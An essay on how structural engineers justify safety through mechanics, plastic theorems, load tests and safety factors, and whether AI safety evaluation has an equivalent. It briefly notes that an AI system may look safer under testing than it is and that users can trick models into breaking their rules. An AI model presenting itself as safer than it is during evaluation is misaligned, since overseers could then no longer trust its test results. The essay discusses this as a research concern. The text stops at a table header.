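# Safety factors and mechanical theory in structural engineering, and whether AI has an equivalent

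## Why a bridge is trusted without being tested to collapse

Structural engineers rarely break a full-size structure to learn how strong it is. They calculate its strength using mechanics, the physics of forces and how materials respond to them, and require more strength than they expect the structure to need. The safety factor is the ratio of the required strength to the expected need. If engineers load-test the finished structure, they stop well short of collapse.

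The Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge in Guizhou province, China, rises 625 metres above a river and has a main span of 1,420 metres. According to RTHK's *World's tallest bridge completes load test in Guizhou* (2025), a team tested it over five days in August 2025 by driving 96 trucks, weighing about 3,300 tonnes in total, onto chosen points of the deck in batches. The team measured displacement and stress in the main span, towers, cables and suspenders, and found that the bridge met the safety standards. The test was the last step before the bridge's scheduled opening in late September.

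During the five days of testing in August, engineers did not load the bridge until a cable snapped, try every mix of vehicles and wind, or test it in frost. Some tests even stay below the ordinary working load. *Field Load Tests and Numerical Analysis of Qingzhou Cable-Stayed Bridge* reports that engineers loaded a cable-stayed bridge in Fuzhou to about 80–95% of the load that the design code specifies for normal service. Few people would call drivers reckless for crossing bridges tested this way, as they do every day.

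### The objection and the usual reply

People debating AI safety use this practice as a counterexample. Many AI safety researchers hold that passing tests cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, because the system may behave differently in untested conditions. A commenter in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a discussion on an AI safety research forum, wrote that without mathematical models, nobody knows how to extrapolate experimental results from current AI systems to superintelligent ones.

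The objection to this reasoning is that if a clean test record cannot show that an AI system is safe, it cannot show that a bridge is safe either, yet people are right to cross bridges. Cars seem to support the objection too. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes car safety research as mostly running a test, trying another method if the test goes badly, and taking comfort if it goes well. The essay says that AI safety research would ideally work this way but probably doesn't, partly because an AI system may look safer than it is.

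The usual reply is that tests alone would not show that a bridge is safe, but engineers also have theory and a safety factor. Theory lets them extend the results from the few loads they tested to the many they did not, and the safety factor covers the remaining error. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, describes this practice in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He writes that engineers start with models that range from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole. Because a pass alone is of little use to them, they design tests that produce a lot of data, then compare it with the models to find what the models left out. On that account, the 96 trucks served to check a calculation, which would explain why the team recorded displacement and stress as well as whether the bridge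 stood.

Byrnes also gives an example where a full test was impossible. His former colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat and radiation on Earth but could not test it in the Sun's atmosphere, where it worked the first time. Byrnes says he is not really an expert on high-reliability engineering, so this is a close observer's account rather than a survey of the profession.

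Even if the reply is right about bridges, it gives no reason to trust AI systems unless they also have a theory and a safety margin. People disagree about whether AI systems have these or need them.

### What tests alone can show

Suppose that an engineer knew no mechanics and had only test results. She builds n copies of a bridge, puts each through one trial, and sees no collapse. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

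(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. To bring the bound below 1 in 10,000, an engineer would have to test about 30,000 identical bridges without a collapse. Usually there is only one bridge. The approximation doesn't hold for a single trial, and the exact formula gives a bound of 95%, so one successful test, considered only as statistical evidence, rules out almost nothing.

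The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate is the same in trials as in use, so trial conditions must be like those in use. Testing thirty thousand bridges in still air gives no bound on the failure rate in gales. To bound the failure rate over a bridge's lifetime, the engineer must run each trial for a lifetime or have some reason to think that a shorter trial is equivalent.

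An engineer cannot test a bridge under every condition. Suppose she distinguishes only ten levels of wind, ten temperatures, and ten weights of traffic on each of ten stretches of the deck. That makes 10^12 combinations, and testing one a minute would take about 1.9 million years.

Testers who already know something about the risk can justify a much lower upper bound than 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical case. An older contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read, causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/167, or 1.8%. But suppose the doctors had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and thought it 95% likely that the risk was below 0.75%. Combining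 that expectation with the results from the same 167 patients lowers the bound to 0.11%.

The improvement is only as reliable as the initial expectation. In the same paper, several starting assumptions that statisticians use to represent ignorance give bounds from nearly zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. When no failure has occurred, there is too little data to correct a poor assumption. Mechanics and the record of earlier bridges supply the prior knowledge for a bridge, but it is much less clear what could supply it for an AI system.

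### Load effect, resistance and safety factor on one beam

A single beam is enough to fix the engineering terms. A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end and is free to turn there, like a plank across a ditch. Let it span L = 10 metres, and put a load P of 40 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of four tonnes, at the middle. (The beam's own weight matters in practice, but the example is simpler without it.) Each support pushes up with half the load, P/2, at a distance of L/2 from the middle. The beam at mid-span therefore has to withstand a bending moment, a force multiplied by its lever arm, of

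S = P/2 × L/2 = PL/4 = 100 kilonewton-metres.

This is the **load effect**, S, which is the force, moment or stress that a load produces in a part of a structure. The **resistance**, R, is the largest load effect the part can bear before it fails, and depends on the material and the shape of the cross-section. If this beam can bear 200 kilonewton-metres, R/S is 2, and the load would have to double, to 80 kilonewtons, before the beam failed.

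The **safety factor** is the ratio of resistance to expected load effect that a design must reach. If the rules require a factor of 2, the beam just passes. The real load may be heavier than the expected 40 kilonewtons, and the real steel may be weaker than the designer assumed, so engineers set the factor with such errors in mind.

A **limit state** is a condition beyond which a structure no longer does its job. One is collapse, which the beam reaches when S reaches R. Another is excessive sag. Under 60 kilonewtons the beam would not break, but it might bend enough to crack the floor above it, so an engineer has to check for sag separately. "Safe" always means safe with respect to a specified limit state.

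### Trained networks and the conditions of their use

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is made differently. It takes numbers that encode an input, such as a text or a picture, and passes them through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps to produce numbers that encode an answer. Engineers call the adjustable numbers in this calculation parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They usually start at random values. A training program then feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process a vast number of times. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but they don't choose the resulting computation. A beam's designer chooses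 its depth because she knows how depth affects resistance, whereas a parameter has its value because that value helped reduce the error during training.

The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes most current AI work as building and training enormous networks, with little ambition left to understand minds. The exception is research into what goes on inside trained networks, which the essay describes as a possible foundation for a later science.

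A neural network learns from examples and testers judge it on further examples, so how well it works in use depends heavily on whether later cases resemble them. **Distribution shift** is a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. Byrnes gives the example of a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track. It may work 99.99% of the time there, but only 10% of the time or never at high speed in cold rain (the figures are invented). He would call such a car reliable but not robust, and he thinks language models are much the same. He is willing to believe that engineers can make a model do a specific thing in a specific situation 99.99% of the time. But he says that models sometimes go badly wrong in odd situations, and that nobody has yet built one that users could not trick into breaking its rules. He argues that when there is a distribution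 shift, engineers need to understand the system well enough to predict how it will behave in the new conditions.

Developers can also try to keep the shift small. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on safety-critical systems at Stanford, recommends running simulations whose mix of scenarios matches the real world as closely as possible, then deploying in a few places, learning from that, and expanding gradually. He remarks that nobody would want the first bridge they ever built to be the Golden Gate. The driverless-car company Waymo has expanded in this gradual way.

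That advice is sensible as long as each step resembles the one before. Byrnes worries about AI systems that would found and run companies on their own for years, doing things nobody has yet thought of, where no safe trial comes close to the real conditions. A bridge designer is better placed because she can specify in advance that the bridge must stay up and sway no more than a stated amount under stated traffic and wind.

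Safety claims also differ in how much they cover. An **average-case claim** is about typical behaviour, such as a model giving a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of the kind people sent last month. A **worst-case claim** is about every case in a stated range, such as no request of under 1,000 words getting a dangerous answer. Tests with no failures can support the average-case claim through the 3/n rule, but they can establish the worst-case claim only if they cover the whole range. A single counterexample refutes the worst-case claim.

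Engineers can find the worst position for a load on the beam with one line of algebra. If the beam has span L, a load P at a distance a from one support produces a largest moment of Pa(L − a)/L. That moment is never more than PL/4, its value when the load is at mid-span, so checking that one case covers every position. Nobody has a comparable formula for all the requests people might send to a language model.

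A model that answers a million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them fails a hundred times a day. The average failure rate is also a poor guide to how often people who deliberately look for failures will find them, because they do not send typical requests.

The implications of the bridge comparison for AI therefore depend on whether any theory of trained networks justifies using results from tested conditions to predict behavior under untested ones. They also depend on whether a network can have a margin at all. In the beam, R and S are both bending moments, and a designer can increase the ratio between them by specifying a deeper section. For a network, engineers would need to identify two comparable quantities and something they could change to increase the ratio between them.

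## How mechanics carries a few tests to untested loads

Structural mechanics justifies predictions about bridges beyond the loads that were tested. It is a **mechanistic theory**, a theory that derives how a thing behaves from its parts and the laws they obey. An engineer measures how a small piece of steel stretches, then calculates how a whole bridge will respond to traffic that has never crossed it. For this calculation she needs a law for how the material deforms under load, the balance of forces, and the condition that the parts still fit together after they deform.

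### From a steel sample to a whole structure

A laboratory cuts a small bar, called a coupon, from the steel and pulls it in a machine that records force and stretch. Suppose the coupon has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres. Under a pull of 20 kilonewtons the stress, or force per unit area, is 200 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). If a marked length of 100 millimetres grows by 0.1 millimetres, the strain, or stretch per unit length, is 0.001. Half the pull gives half the stretch, and the bar springs back when the machine lets go. Engineers call this behaviour elastic, and Hooke's law describes it:

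stress = E × strain,

where E measures the stiffness of the material and is 200,000 N/mm² for this coupon.

A common structural steel yields at a stress of around 250 N/mm². It then keeps stretching at almost constant stress, to many times the strain at which it yielded, and no longer springs back fully. **Ductility** is this capacity to deform a great deal before breaking while still carrying load. Designers usually simplify the measured stress-strain curve to a sloping line followed by a flat one. According to Kurrer and Huerta's history of plastic design in steel, *Beitrag zur Geschichte plastischer Berechnungsmethoden im Stahlbau*, the Delft professor N. C. Kist proposed designing with this simplified curve in 1920.

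Stress is force per unit area and strain is stretch per unit length, so the relation between them doesn't depend on the size of the coupon. The engineer then assumes that every small piece of steel in the bridge follows the same relation, which she can check by pull-testing more coupons from the same delivery.

The next step is to apply equilibrium. When a structure is at rest, the forces on it add up to zero, and so do their moments about any point. The same is true of any piece the engineer imagines cutting out of it. For a simply supported beam, equilibrium alone gives the bending moment. For most structures, it leaves some forces undetermined. Jacques Heyman, one of the main contributors to twentieth-century structural theory, explains this with a four-legged table in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* (2018). Equilibrium supplies three equations, which would be enough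 for a tripod, but the table has four unknown leg forces.

If a 400-newton weight sits at the exact centre of a square table, equilibrium requires diagonally opposite legs to carry equal forces, and any two neighbouring legs to carry 200 newtons between them. Two neighbouring legs could therefore carry 100 newtons each, 150 and 50, or 200 and 0.

The missing equation comes from compatibility, the requirement that the deformed parts still fit together. If the table top stays flat, the legs are identical, and the floor is level and rigid, all four legs must shorten by the same amount. By Hooke's law, they then carry the same force, 100 newtons each.

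An engineer can treat a beam in the same way. Bending stretches one face of the beam and shortens the other, and combining the three requirements gives the sag at mid-span under a central load P:

sag = PL³/(48EI),

where L is the span and I is a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. She knows everything on the right-hand side before anyone loads the beam, since E comes from the coupon and the rest from a tape measure. Computer programs apply the same reasoning to thousands of connected pieces at once. They give the load effect in every member under any load within the theory's **range of validity**, the conditions within which its assumptions hold and its predictions have been checked.

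### Adding loads together

As long as stresses stay below yield and the structure hardly changes shape, all these equations are linear. Doubling a load then doubles its effect, and the effect of two loads acting together is the sum of their separate effects, which engineers call superposition.

Suppose a load of 40 kilonewtons at the middle of a simply supported beam makes the middle sag by 8 millimetres, and the same load a quarter of the way along makes the middle sag by 5.5 millimetres. An engineer can now predict, without testing it, that 20 kilonewtons at the middle and 80 at the quarter point will together make the middle sag by 4 + 11 = 15 millimetres. The second measurement also checked the theory, which predicts that it will be 11/16 of the first.

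With superposition, ten tests, each with a load on one stretch of the deck, are enough to predict the effects of all ten billion ways of spreading ten possible weights of traffic over ten stretches. One test may be enough to predict the sag at mid-span. By Maxwell's reciprocal theorem, the sag at A under a load at B equals the sag at B under the same load at A. A single load at mid-span, with gauges at ten points, therefore shows how much the same load at each of those points would lower mid-span. Steady wind pressure and temperature add further terms to the sum.

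Superposition fails when part of the structure yields, when a support lifts off, or when the structure moves so much that the forces act along noticeably different lines. The cables of a long suspension bridge change shape under load, so engineers analyze such bridges with non-linear equations. Equilibrium, compatibility and the material law still apply, but engineers have to calculate each combination of large loads separately.

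### Steel frames that disagreed with the calculation

In the early 1930s, engineers measured stresses in steel-framed buildings under construction in London. They found "startling discrepancies" between the measurements and the elastic calculations, according to *The establishment of plastic design in the UK* (2009). Very small, unpredictable defects of manufacture or construction could greatly change the actual stresses.

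Heyman's table shows how this happens. Restaurant tables rock because one leg is a fraction of a millimetre off the ground, and a leg in the air carries no load. With the 400-newton weight at the centre, the diagonally opposite leg carries no load either, so the other two carry 200 newtons each, twice the calculated force. The calculation was arithmetically correct, but it assumed a floor and legs more perfect than any real ones.

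Predictions of collapse were much more accurate. Kurrer and Huerta describe bending tests that Hermann Maier-Leibnitz published in 1928, on steel beams running over two equal spans. Small settlements of the supports change the elastic stresses considerably, but they did not affect the load the beams could carry. In 1930 Josef Fritsche recalculated several researchers' tests with the simplified law for steel. His percentage errors in predicted strength were never larger than the percentage variation in the steel's yield stress.

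Suppose each table leg is ductile and squashes at a constant 120 newtons. The two legs that touch the floor reach 120 newtons and shorten, which lowers the top until the other two legs also touch. Those take the remaining 160 newtons, 80 each, and the table stands regardless of the initial gap.

The general result is the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, also called the safe theorem. If an engineer finds any distribution of internal forces that balances the load and nowhere exceeds the resistance, the structure will not collapse under that load, even if the actual distribution is different. A force of 100 newtons in every table leg is such a distribution, so legs with a resistance of 120 newtons are strong enough, even if the real forces are never 100 newtons.

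For beams and frames, the proof is short and doesn't depend on the actual distribution of forces. If the structure started to collapse, it would bend at a few fully yielded sections, which engineers call plastic hinges. Each hinge resists with a constant moment M_p, the plastic moment, and absorbs energy M_p × θ as it turns through an angle θ. The load would have to supply the total, ΣM_pθ. The engineer's assumed distribution has a moment m, smaller than M_p, at each of those sections. Since these moments balance the load, the work the load does in any small movement equals Σmθ (engineers call this the principle of virtual work). That is less than ΣM_pθ, so the load can't supply enough energy for the collapse to begin.

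The Soviet engineer A. A. Gvozdev proved the theorems in 1936, but his proof appeared only in Russian and few people abroad noticed it. Kurrer and Huerta report that William Prager's group at Brown University in effect rediscovered the theorems in the early 1950s. Heyman spent several years with that group. In 1956 he published a book on steel frames with M. R. Horne and John Baker, who had directed the British research. The book was the first on structural analysis to state the theorems and apply them to design. British rules had allowed plastic design in steel since 1948.

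Heyman concludes that a structure's actual state cannot be calculated, because its internal forces depend on tiny movements that nobody can know. He admits that this is awkward for teachers of engineering. He still considers the standard elastic calculation a good basis for design, because it gives one set of forces that balances the load and that the structure can bear.

### A beam with fixed ends

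Take a steel beam that spans 8 metres between two walls, which hold its ends so firmly that they cannot turn. Its plastic moment is 200 kilonewton-metres (kNm), and it carries a uniform load of w kilonewtons per metre (kN/m). To keep the numbers simple, assume that a section stays elastic up to 200 kNm and then yields all at once. Each end bends in the opposite direction to the middle, and by equilibrium the sizes of the two moments satisfy

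end moment + mid-span moment = wL²/8 = 8w.

An engineer who doesn't know how well the walls grip the beam may treat it as simply supported. She sets the end moments to zero, so the middle must carry a moment of 8w. This reaches 200 kNm at w = 25 kN/m, and by the safe theorem the beam can carry that load.

Since the ends cannot turn, compatibility gives elastic moments of wL²/12 at the ends and wL²/24 at mid-span. At 25 kN/m these are 133 and 67 kNm, so she has overestimated the mid-span moment by a factor of three and missed the end moments.

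As the load grows, the ends yield first, at 37.5 kN/m, when the middle carries only 100 kNm. The yielded ends rotate but still carry 200 kNm each, and the middle takes all the further load. The middle can carry another 100 kNm, which allows another 12.5 kN/m of load, so it yields at 50 kN/m. The beam then has hinges at both ends and in the middle, and it collapses.

| Load (kN/m) | Situation | End moments (kNm) | Mid-span moment (kNm) |
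|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Engineer's assumption, ends free to turn | 0 | 200 |
| 25 | Elastic beam with fixed ends | 133 | 67 |
| 37.5 | Ends start to yield | 200 | 100 |
| 50 | Collapse | 200 | 200 |

The Hungarian engineer Gábor Kazinczy reached this result by experiment in 1914. Kurrer and Huerta describe his tests on fixed-ended beams with spans of 5.6 and 6 metres, each a steel section cast into concrete. He concluded that such a beam must yield at three cross-sections before it fails, so a designer could provide for a moment of wL²/16 instead of the wL²/12 given by elastic theory.

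The engineer's mistake about the supports wastes some steel, since the beam can carry twice what she calculated. If the walls let the ends turn slightly, or one wall has sunk by a few millimetres, first yield comes at a different load, but the collapse load stays at 50 as long as the ends can still develop 200 kNm. If the walls don't grip the ends at all, the beam still carries 25. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because an engineer who counted on 200 kNm at the ends, but got connections that could bear no moment, would have a beam that collapsed at 25 instead of 50. Her calculation can be safe even if she is wrong about how the structure shares out the forces, but only if the structure has the resistances she assumed.

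### Conditions for the safe theorem

The theorem requires ductility. At 45 kN/m, moments of 180 kNm at the ends and 180 kNm in the middle would balance the load and stay below the steel beam's strength of 200 kNm, so the beam is safe. A brittle beam of the same strength would break at 37.5 kN/m, because its ends would snap and stop carrying any moment, leaving the middle to carry 300 kNm. Heyman therefore excludes cast iron and glass.

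No part may buckle before the hinges have formed. Karl Girkmann, an engineer in Vienna who published a plastic design method for frames in 1931–32, already listed several such conditions. Thin parts of a steel section must not fold early, the joints must not fail before the members, and the extra bending caused by the frame's deformation must be negligible.

In 1935 Fritz Stüssi and Curt Kollbrunner used a beam over three spans to argue that the plastic method was unsafe. The load acts at the middle of the central span, which has length L. Plastic theory gives a collapse load of 8M_p/L, however long the two side spans are. But very long side spans are so flexible that they hardly restrain the central one, which then behaves like a simply supported beam and should fail at half that load, 4M_p/L.

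P. S. Symonds and B. G. Neal resolved the paradox in 1952 by calculating the movements. The middle yields first when the side spans are long, and the longer they are, the further it must rotate before they carry their share of the load. As their length approaches infinity, so do the required rotation and sag. No steel is that ductile, and the theorem assumes small displacements. Kazinczy had pointed out the excessive sag in 1931, but few people noticed, and designers in German-speaking countries stayed with elastic theory. Stüssi was right that the method could give an unsafe answer for some beams, and engineers can identify those beams by calculating the rotation.

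### Heyman's stone arches

Heyman extended the theorem from ductile steel to masonry in 1966 by assuming that joints between stones cannot resist tension, that the stones never crush, and that they do not slide over one another. Under these assumptions, an arch fails by opening at several joints, which act as hinges. The forces between the stones follow a path called the line of thrust. In Heyman's version of the theorem, as given in *Limit analysis of strut nets* (2022), an arch is stable if at least one line of thrust that balances the loads fits inside the masonry.

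The safety of a masonry arch is therefore a question of geometry. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) gives the minimum thickness of a semicircular arch under its own weight as about 1/18 of the span, so an 18-metre arch must be at least about 1 metre thick. Designers typically make an arch two or three times as thick as the minimum. Huerta also tries a design based on stress, for sandstone that crushes at 20 N/mm². Keeping the stress to a fifth of that requires only 80 millimetres more than the minimum thickness. The arch would then have a safety factor of five against crushing but would be close to folding up.

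Masonry also has cases where the theorem fails. Bagi's *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* describes a tower of two blocks on a sloping foundation. The weight of the upper block passes exactly through the edge of the joint, so the forces balance, but the slightest push topples it. In two other examples, a roof and an arch, the blocks collapse without a push, even though a balanced set of forces can be calculated. Bagi shows that the usual version of the theorem covers only movements in which neighbouring blocks do not shift along their joints, and she derives a more careful version. An inexperienced engineer could see that her examples will fall, but she warns that a computer analysis could pass the same arrangement hidden inside a complicated building.

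### Small models and large structures

In Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), one character argues that a large machine is weaker than a small one with the same proportions. Another thinks the two should be equally robust, because mechanics rests on geometry, in which size makes no difference. *Galileo on Scaling*, by Fowler, reproduces the first character's example of a wooden rod sticking out of a wall, a hundred times as long as it is wide. Among rods with those proportions, only one size can just support itself. Any larger rod breaks under its own weight, and any smaller one can carry some additional load.

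By the square-cube law, doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional areas by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. For a solid, simply supported steel beam twenty times as long as it is deep, the largest stress from its own weight is 15γL, where L is the beam's length and γ is the weight of steel per unit volume, about 77 kilonewtons per cubic metre. This stress is about 1.2 N/mm² at a length of 1 metre and reaches the yield stress of 250 N/mm² at 216 metres. An engineer can calculate that limit from tests on a steel coupon and a small beam, though a successful test of the small beam alone would not reveal it.

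Model builders use the same law to correct their tests. A one-tenth scale model made of the original material has the same stresses as the real structure when the forces on it are one hundredth as large. The model's own weight is only one thousandth of the real structure's, so they hang extra weights on it that total nine times its own weight.

Masonry arches need no such correction, and Huerta argues that Galileo was wrong to include palaces and temples in his rule. When an arch is scaled up, its line of thrust scales with it and still fits inside the stone. The stress rises, but in historical masonry it is usually far too low to matter. The main piers of St Peter's in Rome carry an average stress of 1.7 N/mm². Huerta estimates that with the same sandstone, stress would begin to govern the design of an arch only at a span of about 128 metres. As Huerta notes in *Block models of the masonry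 arch and vault*, medieval builders could therefore learn from small arches how to build large ones. A builder who scaled up steel beams in the same way would eventually make one that was too weak.

### Buckling, fracture and resonance

Press on the ends of a steel bar 1 metre long and 20 millimetres square. By the coupon's yield stress it should squash at 100 kilonewtons, but it bows sideways and fails at about 26. The ordinary linear calculation misses this because it treats the bar as straight. Once the bar has bowed, the force P acts off-centre and bends it further, while its stiffness pushes it straight again. The two effects balance at the buckling load:

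P_c = π²EI/L².

E and I also govern gentle bending, so an engineer can measure them at harmless loads and calculate the load at which her linear theory stops working. She can also find this buckling load, P_c, without reaching it, by compressing the bar and measuring how its bow grows with the load. No real bar is perfectly straight, and under a load P its initial bow grows in proportion to 1/(1 − P/P_c). At 13 kilonewtons, half the buckling load, the bow has doubled.

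Brittle fracture depends on cracks, and an ordinary coupon has none. In a wide plate with a crack of length 2a, the crack runs when the stress reaches K/√(πa), where K is the toughness, measured in separate tests on cracked samples. In many steels, toughness falls in the cold. If the crack is 50 millimetres long and the toughness is 150 N/mm²·√m, the plate would need a stress of 535 N/mm² to fracture, so it yields first, at 250 N/mm². If cold reduces the toughness to 50 N/mm²·√m, the plate breaks at 178 N/mm² without yielding, and the safe theorem no longer applies to it, however ductile the uncracked coupon was.

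Loads can also repeat at a regular frequency. If that frequency matches the structure's natural frequency, the movement builds up until damping, the gradual loss of energy in vibration, limits it. In a simple structure with 1% of the minimum damping that would prevent it from swinging back and forth, the movement can reach 50 times what the same force would cause if steady. When the force repeats at a tenth of the natural frequency, treating it as steady predicts the movement to within about 1%.

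For each of these dangers, the engineer has a number that marks where her simpler theory stops applying: a buckling load, a fracture stress or a natural frequency. The linear calculation doesn't produce these numbers by itself. She has to know each mechanism exists and check for it separately, so she can't calculate a limit for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

### Comparing load tests with predictions

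A load test can expose such a gap if engineers compare the result with a prediction. Kommersant's *Два путепровода Южной широтной магистрали в Петербурге испытали нагрузкой в 324 тонны* reports that engineers calculated the deformations to expect in two St Petersburg overpasses before 12 loaded dump trucks, 324 tonnes in all, drove onto them.

A Chinese newspaper report, 李 (2026), *松花江特大桥副航道桥通过荷载试验*, describes a more detailed test on a cable-stayed bridge near Harbin. The engineers chose six critical cross-sections and five load cases, with up to 12 trucks at a time. They added the trucks in steps and measured strain at 124 points, displacement at 33, and the forces in selected cables. In their preliminary analysis, the stresses, sags and cable forces were within the calculated limits and the structure was still elastic. They also measured the bridge's natural frequencies and damping, which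 a test with stationary trucks would not have shown.

The test is very weak evidence if it counts only as one trial without a failure. It is much stronger evidence as a comparison with theory, because any of the 157 gauge readings could have differed from the prediction in any load case. But the readings are not independent, because one wrong assumption about a support would make many of them differ from the prediction together. Loading the bridge in steps also checks superposition. If the sag per truck stays constant and the bridge returns to its original shape afterwards, the response is linear and elastic over that range.

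A bridge that sags far less than predicted is still "within the calculated limits", but an engineer should want to know why. Two identical planks stacked so that they slide freely are twice as stiff as one plank, and gluing them together makes them eight times as stiff as one. If an engineer predicted the sag of loose planks and measured a quarter of it, something is holding the planks together. When a bridge deck and the girders under it bend as one piece, bridge engineers call this composite action. *Diagnostic and Proof Load Tests on Bridges* (Catbas and Lantsoght, 2020) includes a paper on identifying it from truck tests. Whether the designer may rely on the extra stiffness depends on its cause, since friction or a weak bond that holds under a few trucks may slip under a heavier load.

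Such surprises are common enough that Bakht and Jaeger (1990) subtitled their paper *Bridge Testing* "A Surprise Every Time". They give examples of deceptive bridge behaviour that only a field test could explain. Researchers in Illinois began testing slab bridges because the calculated traffic limits were often too cautious (Illinois Center for Transportation, *Loading up*). Shenton and Chajes (2009), in *Experiences in Testing and Modeling for Bridge Maintenance and Rehabilitation*, see the real advantage in combining tests with numerical models.

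In a proof load test, engineers apply a load above the one they intend to allow. If the bridge bears it without damage, they know that it could carry at least that much load in that arrangement. Tests at ordinary traffic loads mostly check stiffness, which is a poor guide to strength. A bridge with a badly made weld may sag exactly as predicted until the weld breaks. To estimate the collapse load, engineers rely on yield stresses from coupons, on theory, and on tests to destruction of beams, joints and, rarely, disused bridges.

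## What a safety factor covers and how its size is set

For most of the safety factor's history, engineers chose its size by judgement. Since the middle of the twentieth century they have also used probability theory, though they have fitted the results to structures that earlier engineers designed by judgement.

### Permissible stress

Nineteenth-century engineers typically divided the load that broke a test piece by a round number to get the load they would allow. Code writers later expressed the same idea as a permissible stress. The designer calculates the stresses under the expected loads, assuming the structure stays elastic, and keeps them below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material fails. If steel yields at 250 N/mm² and the code permits 60% of that, the limit is 150 N/mm² and the safety factor is 5/3.

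Bruce Ellingwood, a structural engineer who led the later American reform, uses the same 5/3 as an example in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. He writes that nobody knew the risk of failure for a structure designed with that factor. The standard-writers had set the number by a value judgement based on past experience. Safety factors generally came down over a century of increasingly formal calculation.

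The permitted fraction depended on the material. The National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, collected several examples in a 1980 report on building loads. Each implies a safety factor:

| Material | Permitted fraction of strength | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|
| Structural steel, compact sections in bending | 0.66 of yield stress | 1.5 |
| Steel reinforcement in concrete (1951 code) | 0.5 of yield stress | 2 |
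| Concrete (1951 code) | 0.225 to 0.45 of strength | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| Timber | 0.2 to 0.25 of short-term strength of small clear samples | 4 to 5 |

A large timber beam with knots in it, loaded for years, is weaker than a small flawless sample in a short test. Part of the safety factor for timber corrects for this difference, so not all of the factor is spare strength.

*A history of the safety factors* (2011), on British building codes, describes it as strange that engineers calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50–100%. This is less strange if the margin covers things the calculation leaves out. But a single number can't show which things it covers, or how much of the margin is for each.

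### Two structures that a single factor misjudges

The National Bureau of Standards gives the example of two roofs, one much heavier than the other, designed for the same snow load and the same permissible stresses. Suppose the expected snow load is 1 kilonewton per square metre (kN/m²) and the roofs weigh 4 and 1 kN/m². With a safety factor of 5/3, the heavy roof can carry 5 × 5/3 = 8.3 kN/m². Subtracting its own weight leaves 4.3 kN/m² for snow, so it fails at 4.3 times the expected load. The light roof can carry 2 × 5/3 = 3.3 kN/m² and fails at 2.3 times the expected snow load. Engineers can calculate a roof's weight quite accurately but cannot predict the worst snowfall nearly as well, so the light roof is more likely to fail even though both have the same safety factor.

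The method is more dangerous when one load counteracts another. In another of the report's examples, a structure's weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the design wind pulls on one side with 500 psi, leaving a net tension there of 100 psi. The material can bear 200 psi in tension, so the factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is only 20% higher than expected, the pull rises to 600 psi, the net tension reaches 200 psi, and the material cracks. Investigators have blamed this effect for the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

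### Freudenthal's objection and the reliability index

Shortly after the Second World War, the American Society of Civil Engineers and its British counterpart each appointed a committee to put design for safety on a more rational basis. Galambos recounts in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that each committee had at least one member who had worked on aircraft design. Wartime work on aircraft had made engineers more aware that loads and material strengths vary at random, and that statistics could describe some of this variation.

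Alfred Freudenthal, a civil engineer at Columbia University, supplied much of the theory. Freudenthal (1956) outlined how to calculate safety factors from a structure's economics and the expected variation in its loads and strengths. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (Freudenthal, 1961) then defined the safety factor itself as a frequency distribution. If we could build the same bridge many times and expose each copy to a lifetime of traffic, R/S would differ each time. A factor of 2 describes only the middle of that spread. In the 1962 printing, Freudenthal concluded that no single value of the factor has any engineering significance except as a "measure of location", such as a mean or median. He wanted to replace it with the probability of failure.

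The simplest way to calculate that probability is to assume that R and S are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let their means be μR and μS. Let their standard deviations, which measure the typical distance of a value from its mean, be σR and σS. The structure fails when R − S is below zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean μR − μS and standard deviation √(σR² + σS²). The **reliability index** is the number of these standard deviations between the mean difference and zero:

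β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²).

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from its mean.

Take a steel tie with a mean resistance of 1,000 kilonewtons (kN) and a mean load effect of 500 kN. Its central safety factor, the ratio of the two means, is 2. If both standard deviations are 100 kN, then

β = 500 / √(100² + 100²) = 500 / 141 = 3.54,

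and the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000. Now suppose that the load is less predictable and its standard deviation is 200 kN:

β = 500 / √(100² + 200²) = 500 / 224 = 2.24.

The probability of failure is now about 1.3%, roughly sixty times higher, although the safety factor is still 2. Bringing β back to 3.54 would require a mean resistance of 1,291 kN, which is a safety factor of 2.58. If the engineer could instead reduce both standard deviations to 50 kN, a factor of 1.5 would give the same β.

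| Mean R (kN) | Mean S (kN) | σR (kN) | σS (kN) | Central factor | β | Probability of failure |
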